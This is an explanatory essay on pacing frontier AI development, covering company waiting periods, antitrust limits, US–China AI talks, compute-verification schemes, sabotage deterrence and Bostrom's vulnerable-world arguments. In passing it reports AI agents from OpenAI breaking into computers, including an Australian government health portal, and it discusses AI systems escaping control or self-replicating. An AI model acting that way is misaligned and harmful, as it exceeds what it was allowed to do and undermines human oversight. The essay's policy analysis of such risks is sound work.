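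Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

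| Waiting period | Most it could add over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days, or under three months |
| 60 days | 360 days, or about a year |
| 90 days | 540 days, or about a year and a half |

The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during each wait. Amodei's legal minimum could therefore come close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September, but Anthropic's own rule could not. That difference roughly measures how much more delay he is willing to accept if his rivals must accept it too.

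OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also called for shared limits that would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a laboratory that slows down without shared standards can't know whether others are doing the same. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not say who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. The details were unsettled even inside OpenAI, where in October Altman had described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry was discussing, as The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

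### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that companies calling for restraint want to protect their own position. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only the largest laboratories can afford large legal teams, so they will help write the rules and then "close the club" behind them. He also objects that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who would oversee it. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz.

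The timing did not ease these suspicions. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds were also having to buy them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where it listed the cost of safety measures among the risks for investors. This makes the announcement less novel but the delay more believable, because a company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic had probably moved something.

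Amodei responds to the charge that regulation would burden small companies by arguing that the rules should exempt those unlikely to build frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. A company just under the threshold would at least have to prepare to comply once it grows past it.

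The effect on competition also depends on the rule. A fixed cost, such as a large compliance department, favours big companies because they can spread it over more sales. A limit on the most capable models restrains the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up. A ban on new training above a size that only two companies have reached would instead preserve their advantage.

A leading company may profit from a rule that also makes disaster less likely, so the companies' motives don't show whether slowing down is wise. But competition and safety can conflict. In the previous section's models, each additional company in the race increases the danger, while critics of pacing want more companies to compete. A government that accepted both arguments would need to control the pace of development without choosing which companies succeed.

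### What outside authority can add

The US government's first attempt to do this was voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It might make each company trust the others a little more, but it does not change what a company gains by racing.

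State laws have more force but narrower aims. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York have laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and model test results. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also backed an Illinois bill, SB 315. Publication makes broken promises easier to notice, but a company that publishes a reckless plan may still have met its legal duty. Companies can also keep compliance separate from their own safety policies. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept its own scaling policy alongside it.

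Audits go further because someone outside the company checks its claims. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally, or sell it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one. He compares this to the inspections an aircraft must pass before flying. A national waiting period would also remove the need for a conditional promise, because every American company would have to wait at the same time. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. thezvi agrees, but doubts that audits will matter unless an auditor can stop something.

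Goldstein, writing before the summer, expected political deadlock in Washington to last for years. He wanted the leading companies to form a coalition with common testing rules and a jointly funded research body. This would be quicker than legislation, but competition law could hinder it. Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down can look like a cartel. Suppose three companies agree not to train a more capable model for six months. Each can keep charging for its existing models without fear that the other two will release a better one, so all three would benefit even if the danger were imaginary. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers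 that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Companies could more easily defend an agreement on how to test models than one on how fast to develop them.

A company can therefore stop alone at any time, but it takes a legal risk if it promises a rival that it will stop if the rival does too. A stag hunt requires that kind of promise. Altman avoided the problem by publicly copying Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. Companies could copy one another's pauses in the same way, but any of them could stop copying at any time. Congress could grant an exemption for safety agreements or impose the limit itself, but by early December 2026 it had passed neither Amodei's waiting period nor a common limit on capability.

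### The five measures

Only a few American companies would have to hold back at first. If a company has four serious rivals and each is independently 90% likely to keep an agreement, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds confidence that the original stag hunt required. A fifth such rival would lower the chance to 59%.

Companies have much to gain from cheating, because a few months can separate the leader from the rest and investors pay heavily for the lead. Cheating is also hard to detect. Competitors learn about a new model when its developer announces it, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked when the company planned to start training. Embedded evaluators could make cheating easier to detect more quickly than any other measure, if the companies let them see enough.

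There is less time to react to dangers from AI than there was in most of the earlier cases. Foam makers broke the ozone treaty for about six years without ruining the ozone layer's recovery, whereas Amodei thought AI agents might become far more destructive within a year.

Compensation has received the least attention. Amodei's principles and OpenAI's proposal would spread the sacrifice by applying the same limits to everyone, but neither includes compensation for a company that would lose its chance to overtake the leader. Pledges to share the profits of very capable AI could help, but they are not part of either plan.

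## The United States and China on advanced AI

Opponents of slowing American AI often argue that Chinese companies would carry on. An agreement between the two governments would answer that objection, and in 2026 they began to discuss AI regularly. They have promised to talk, to warn each other about accidents and, by one American official's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build.

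### From the 2024 statement to the incident channel

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, so both gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

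Trump discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September. They include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

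The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI. A more serious gap was that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Like the 1963 hotline, the channel was easy to accept because neither side has to give up any capability. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent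 breached a government health portal there.

American oversight of the companies still depends largely on September's voluntary accord. Its signatories have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said that minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

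The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this understanding. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions.

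Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding's effect depends largely on what "involved" means. A commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm each strike. An officer given ten seconds to approve fifty computer-selected targets could also count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's advice. An enemy could not tell from a missile's flight whether a person had approved the strike. The understanding might still influence how each military designs its systems, but neither side could use it as proof of the other's restraint.

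On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days earlier. The rules aimed to stop Chinese companies that could not import the best chips from renting them in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

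American chip policy has loosened at times as well as tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, and began to judge each application separately (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

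Rivals can compete and negotiate at the same time, as Washington and Moscow did for decades. But the US-China talks so far have dealt with accidents, not with who gets ahead, which is the concern of the chip rules. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Before Shenzhen, Bessent had hoped for a little more, including an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

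### AI and Cold War missiles compared

The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their missiles despite deep distrust, but AI differs from missiles in ways that mostly make it harder to limit.

| | Long-range missiles in 1972 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What others can count | Silos | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most uses |
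| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Private companies with customers around the world |
| Value of being first | Small once both sides could retaliate | Unknown, possibly decisive |
| Stable balance | Each side could retaliate after an attack | None that anyone has identified |
| Main source of danger | The rival's decision to fire | The rival, and systems that their own makers can't control |

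Destroying a missile reduces a country's arsenal, but a country that deletes an AI model may still have a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Any treaty would therefore have to limit the hardware used to make models. Unlike the missile silos that SALT I froze, the chips that train a frontier model also have civilian uses, such as running its commercial services. Inspectors would face the same difficulty as in biology, where legal and illegal work use the same equipment.

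When the United States negotiated the 1972 arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, the American government owned the missiles it was agreeing to limit. In an agreement on advanced AI, it would have to bind companies that own the technology and understand it better than it does. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it would also be promising restraint on behalf of firms that compete with one another.

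History gives some reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would be decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and could not use them to stop the Soviet programme. People who expect a decisive lead reply that AI may speed up its own improvement, which a bomb cannot do. If they are right, a lead of a few months could grow rather than shrink.

Nuclear weapons may supply part of the missing balance. However good American AI becomes, China could still threaten American cities unless AI helped the United States find Chinese missiles or shoot down their warheads. Fear that AI might do so gives China a reason to build more nuclear weapons.

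The last row of the table is the most hopeful. Americans had to fear Soviet missiles but, accidents aside, not their own. An AI system that escapes control may harm its own makers first, which gives each government a reason to be careful whatever the other does, provided it believes in that risk. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, while Trump, in Shenzhen, called AI "almost completely good," with some bad elements that need careful management. These remarks don't show how much either leader would give up for safety.

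### How inspectors could check a limit on training

The most concrete proposals would limit training runs, the long calculations that produce new models. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the level above which Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report a run. An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

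| H200 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 9½ months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

The largest of these sites would use as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes, so satellites and power records could reveal it. The middle-sized one would be much easier to hide among ordinary factories, so inspectors would have to track the chips as well as the buildings.

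The United States and China could start by tracking chips from the factories that make them. Few factories can produce advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Each chip could have an identity number, and its owner would have to show the chip to inspectors on request. If owners have secretly moved 10,000 chips out of a million, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. An unexplained absence would count as a violation, much as an unlicensed uranium mine would have under the 1946 plan.

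Sampling works only for chips on the register, so it would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before the register began, and chips made in secret factories. China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories, and Beijing would expect similar access in return.

Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Other researchers have proposed putting recorders on the cables between chips. An inspector would pick a short stretch of the recording, and the operator would repeat that work on a sealed computer that both sides had examined. If the results matched the recording, the inspector would know that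 the operator had described the work honestly, and would leave without a copy of the model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identified six largely independent methods for overseeing work done on thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that most still needed research.

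If six methods each have a 40% chance of catching a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. If a single deception can defeat several of them, so that the six are only as effective as three independent methods, the chance falls to 78%. Tan's model of a race is also a reason for inspectors to report only whether both sides are keeping to a limit, not how close each is to finishing.

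### What such a limit would miss

A ceiling on operations gets weaker as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years, and 10,000 chips can do in 36 days what used to take them 9½ months. The ceiling would have to keep falling to hold capabilities constant.

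Some progress does not require a large training run. Developers can give an existing model more time to reason, or run thousands of copies of it as agents that work together. A thief who steals a finished model does not need to train one. A determined state could also split training among many small sites, though training would be slower.

Inspectors can't detect new research ideas by counting chips. An agreement could prohibit the most dangerous research as well as the largest training runs, but inspectors would then have to monitor scientists. The American consultants of 1946 thought few capable people would want that job.

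### Racing to secure a lead

Some people conclude that the United States should stop seeking an agreement and try to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he argued that a comfortable American lead would also leave time to make the technology safe. Bessent made a related argument in November, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

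A lead can give developers time to work on safety, as it does in the formal models of a race, but only if they use it that way. Suppose the best American company is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one but only three months ahead of its nearest American rival. If it stops for four months to work on safety, it falls behind that rival. Only a rule for all American companies would let them use the 12 months for safety. The argument for racing therefore supports domestic regulation, which many people who want to race oppose.

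It is also unclear how long export controls can preserve a lead. Chinese commentators argued in July 2026 that further restrictions would push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent has observed that China is ordering few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, which fits that prediction. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he and the commentators are both right, the controls would preserve a lead for now but lose their effect later.

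### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race of this kind is self-defeating. The title refers to the wartime atomic bomb project, which an advisory commission to the US Congress had proposed imitating for AI in November 2024. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, the others have a strong reason to stop that state before it succeeds. They add that the race makes losing control of the technology more likely, and that whoever controls the winning system could escape democratic restraint at home.

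Invented numbers can illustrate the danger of war. Suppose China values the present balance of power at 10, domination by an American superintelligence at 0, and a conflict that stops the American project at 4. If China does nothing and the project has a probability p of succeeding, China's expected value is 10(1 − p). This falls below 4 when p is above 60%, so attacking is then the better option. An American president who announced that victory was nearly certain would therefore give China a reason to strike.

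Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in something like a stag hunt. Their argument is strongest against people who expect AI to give the leader a decisive advantage, and weaker against those who expect a large but ordinary one, such as better weapons and faster economic growth. A rival could tolerate an ordinary advantage, so it would have less reason to attack, and the leader would still have a reason to race.

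The conclusion also depends on leaders fearing a loss of control. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good may prefer winning to mutual restraint, and then the game is a prisoner's dilemma or worse. Even leaders who fear losing control could end up in Tan's "suicide region" if each is sure the other will deploy anyway.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins from a similar premise but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate AI, and that knowing this could deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction.

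A rival could escalate from spying on a project to secretly damaging its training runs, then to openly attacking its power supply or computers, and finally to bombing its data centres. The arrangement needs no treaty and little trust. In the example above, China's readiness to attack once p passes 60% would persuade Washington to keep p lower.

Nuclear deterrence has an important advantage over deterrence by sabotage. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can wait until then to respond. It would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeded, relying on spies' reports about work inside a building. Suppose a real bid for dominance happens in one year out of 50, spies detect it 80% of the time, and they have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in each of the other years. About three quarters of their alarms would be false. A state that acted on every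 alarm would mostly attack ordinary commercial projects, while one that waited for certainty might act too late.

The threat also encourages each side to hide and protect its computers, which makes both sabotage and inspection harder. Moving them underground would take years, but a state that expected an attack would have good reason to start. The threat is aimed at sudden bids, so if both countries improve their systems gradually, neither may ever cross a line that justifies an attack, and either could still lose control of its systems. Wang himself, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

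The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July revealed another problem. If similar agents accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could mistake the intrusion for the start of American sabotage. An incident channel would let Washington explain that the break-in was an accident, though a government that really was sabotaging the laboratory would say the same thing. The channel would still be worth having because it could at least delay retaliation while technicians examined the evidence.

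### A negotiated halt or limit

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. A hidden group of chips at that threshold would need about five years to reach the training limit. Existing models could stay in use.

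The draft's ceiling on training operations would bring frontier training close to a complete halt. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the ceiling would allow. Such a low ceiling would make cheating harder to disguise, because nobody could claim that a large training run was legal. But it would also require both countries to give up most of what their companies are now racing for, and the draft acknowledges that the political will does not exist.

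A milder agreement could set the ceiling near today's largest training runs and raise it as safety improves, but the two countries would want different limits. Washington would resist a common ceiling on each model because it would hold back the United States, which leads, and let China catch up. Beijing would refuse a freeze on the number of advanced chips, since that would preserve the American advantage. The same problem obstructs a three-way nuclear limit.

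Negotiators have a little support in American politics. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Democrats also want tighter controls on sales of AI chips to China, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. A Congress that took both positions might favour restraint at home but make Beijing less willing to join.

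### Would China cheat?

Critics of an AI treaty expect China to sign it and continue in secret. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention, on an enormous scale. But the convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case is better evidence that states cheat when nobody can check than that they always cheat.

If China would gain G from a successful secret project and lose L if inspectors caught it, for example through sanctions and a renewed race, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below G/(G + L). If G and L are both 5, inspectors need to catch half of all violations to deter cheating. If G rises to 45, because the winner would dominate everyone else, they need to catch 90%. The six verification methods would catch 95% if they were truly independent, but only 78%, which is too few, if they were equivalent to three independent methods. People who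 think AI will be decisive therefore have good reason to demand very strong verification.

Two considerations weaken the objection. A Chinese leader who fears losing control of a secret project has less to gain from it, so G would be smaller. Waiting for trustworthy partners also would not make the present race safer, since China is under no obligation to hold back now. A treaty with imperfect inspections could still be better than none if it slowed both sides and gave some warning. But if the United States stopped and China did not, the treaty would be worse than none, so inspectors would have to start work before the cuts began.

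China also has reasons to distrust the United States. The leading American AI laboratories are private and secretive, and Trump has promised to block international rules. A Chinese analyst could fairly doubt that OpenAI or Google would comply with an agreement, since American negotiators cannot yet point to a law that would require it.

### What Chinese analysts and officials propose

China's government has put more effort into global institutions than into a bargain with Washington. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. These efforts emphasise access to the technology. They could help to recruit other countries to a future limit, but they do not restrain China or the United States, and Americans could easily see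 them as a bid for influence. The Chinese side replies that most of the world will not support rules that only preserve the lead of those already ahead. India made much the same point about CFCs, and the parties to the ozone treaty responded by agreeing to fund developing countries' compliance.

Chinese scientists have been more specific about danger. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, agreed with Western colleagues on several "red lines". They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack on its own. Participants at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai called for red lines that governments could verify.

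Red lines about behaviour are attractive because they favour neither the leader nor the follower. But a developer may not discover that a system can cross one until it does, as happened to OpenAI in July. Scientists also cannot commit the Chinese state to them. China does already make companies register AI services before offering them to the public, so it has some of the domestic regulation that an agreement would need, although political content is a major focus of those checks.

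Chinese scholars disagree about how much diplomacy can achieve. After the May summit, an assessment by Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after the Shenzhen meeting that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively, and warned against excessive illusions. The chip rules of that week make his view more persuasive for now.

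### The five measures

| | Incident channel | Limit on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that must hold back | Two | Two at first, then every country with enough advanced chips |
| Gain from cheating | Small, mostly avoiding embarrassment | Very large if a lead in AI is decisive |
| Visibility of cheating | Poor until an accident causes damage abroad | Good for the biggest data centres, poor for hidden chips and copied models |
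| Time to react | The channel adds some | Perhaps a month, if 100,000 chips can finish a forbidden run in 29 days |
| Compensation | None needed | China would want chips or technology, the United States would want proof that China was complying |

Compensation may be less hopeless than it was in 1946, because the United States controls advanced chips that China has wanted. It could sell China better chips on condition that inspectors could see how their owners used them. More chips would also give China more capacity to cheat, so the sales would have to proceed in small steps, each following inspections. The offer will lose value each year if China's weak demand for the H200 means that it is learning to do without American chips.

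## Whether ever more people must be restrained

A limit on large AI training runs could begin with two governments and a few companies, because few others can afford the chips. But if catastrophic weapons keep getting cheaper, later agreements might have to restrain thousands of laboratories or even billions of people. This is one of the main arguments that coordination problems get harder as technology advances. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the best-known source of the argument, though it also covers dangers that only a few states could cause.

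### The urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

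- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

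He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which physics turned out differently, and the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

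Szilard would have struggled to keep this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain the danger, and doing so would have spread the idea. A government could close physics departments, but the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but not all of them. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city, out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

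A weapon could be harder to make than this and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

### Which dangers involve many people

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, and they differ in how many people have to hold back.

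| Type | His example | Who could cause the disaster | Who must hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Any of a great many individuals or small groups | Almost everyone |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | A few powerful states | Those states |
| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Most people, though a few can cheat |
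| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Whoever runs the experiment | Perhaps one laboratory |

A Type-0 disaster is not a coordination problem, because the people involved would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI under Type-2a, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. Most of the dangers in the earlier cases also depended on a few governments or companies. The claim that ever more people must hold back therefore applies mainly to Type-1 technologies, and biology is the most worrying candidate.

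### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose each of n actors independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Actors | Yearly chance of disaster if p is 0.1% | Highest p that keeps the yearly chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
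| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 1 in a million |

If each actor has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, ten actors together have about a 1% chance per year, or about 39% over 50 years. A thousand such actors would probably cause a disaster within two years.

The formula treats all actors as equally risky, but they aren't. When the individual risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. Adding ten thousand very careful laboratories to one with a 1% chance of disaster therefore raises the total only slightly. A government that can identify the few risky actors may not need to restrain the rest much. Bostrom makes a similar point about new biotechnology, which might at first require specialists in a particular kind of laboratory. Screening those specialists could reduce the risk for a few years, until the methods became easy enough for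 others to use.

The actors' risks may also be linked. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain weapon can work. If it can, each of 1,000 groups has a 0.2% yearly chance of using it, and if it can't, the chance is zero. With even odds on whether it works, the average risk per group is still 0.1%, but the chance of disaster in the first year is 43%, compared with 63% if the groups' risks were independent. Links can also raise the risk, for example when one attack inspires others.

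Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. One person might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of almost four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it would prevent devastation in roughly one case in 13.

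### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can cause the same problem. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants to do good and any member can act alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile.

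| People able to act alone | Chance that somebody goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish, reckless or biased on average. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he believed a few could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but had not. Mirror bacteria could raise the same problem if they became cheap to make, because one laboratory that sincerely thought them safe could make them even if every other laboratory refrained.

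The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone when others could also act. They can share their evidence first or, if that isn't possible, each can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, since one person's decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, a person should go ahead only if the estimated value is above 0.54 with two people, or above 1 with four.

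The formula probably overstates the danger among scientists, because they read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. It also applies to vetoes. When talks require consensus, adding parties makes it more likely that at least one will wrongly block a sound agreement.

### Nuclear weapons spread slowly

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Bostrom counted nine in 2019, and South Africa had built a small arsenal and dismantled it. If each nuclear state had a 0.1% yearly chance of starting a catastrophe, the total yearly chance would be about 0.9% with nine states and 2.5% with 25.

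Nuclear bombs became much cheaper to build. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 money. He also cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 money for a later American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 million tons of TNT. But only a country that already had the factories and the plutonium could build one at that price. When a technology becomes cheaper for those who already have it, it doesn't necessarily become easier for anyone else to acquire.

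Kennedy's forecast may also have helped to prevent the spread it predicted, since the same fear led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Bostrom partly credits treaties for the low number of nuclear-armed states. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore evidence against the idea that dangerous technology always spreads quickly, but it doesn't show that such technology would spread slowly without an effort to stop it.

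Counting states also leaves out the people inside them who might be able to launch weapons. Bostrom notes that for part of the Cold War, American commanders several ranks below the president reportedly had authority to launch nuclear weapons. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet launch.

### DNA and AI have become cheaper

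The falling price of synthetic DNA fits the argument better. Custom-made genes cost several dollars per letter of genetic code in the early 2000s and less than ten cents by the late 2010s, so the price of a 10,000-letter order fell from tens of thousands of dollars to under $1,000. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that kits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses sell online for a few hundred dollars. But an attacker would also need knowledge and laboratory skill, which have not become easier to acquire in the same way.

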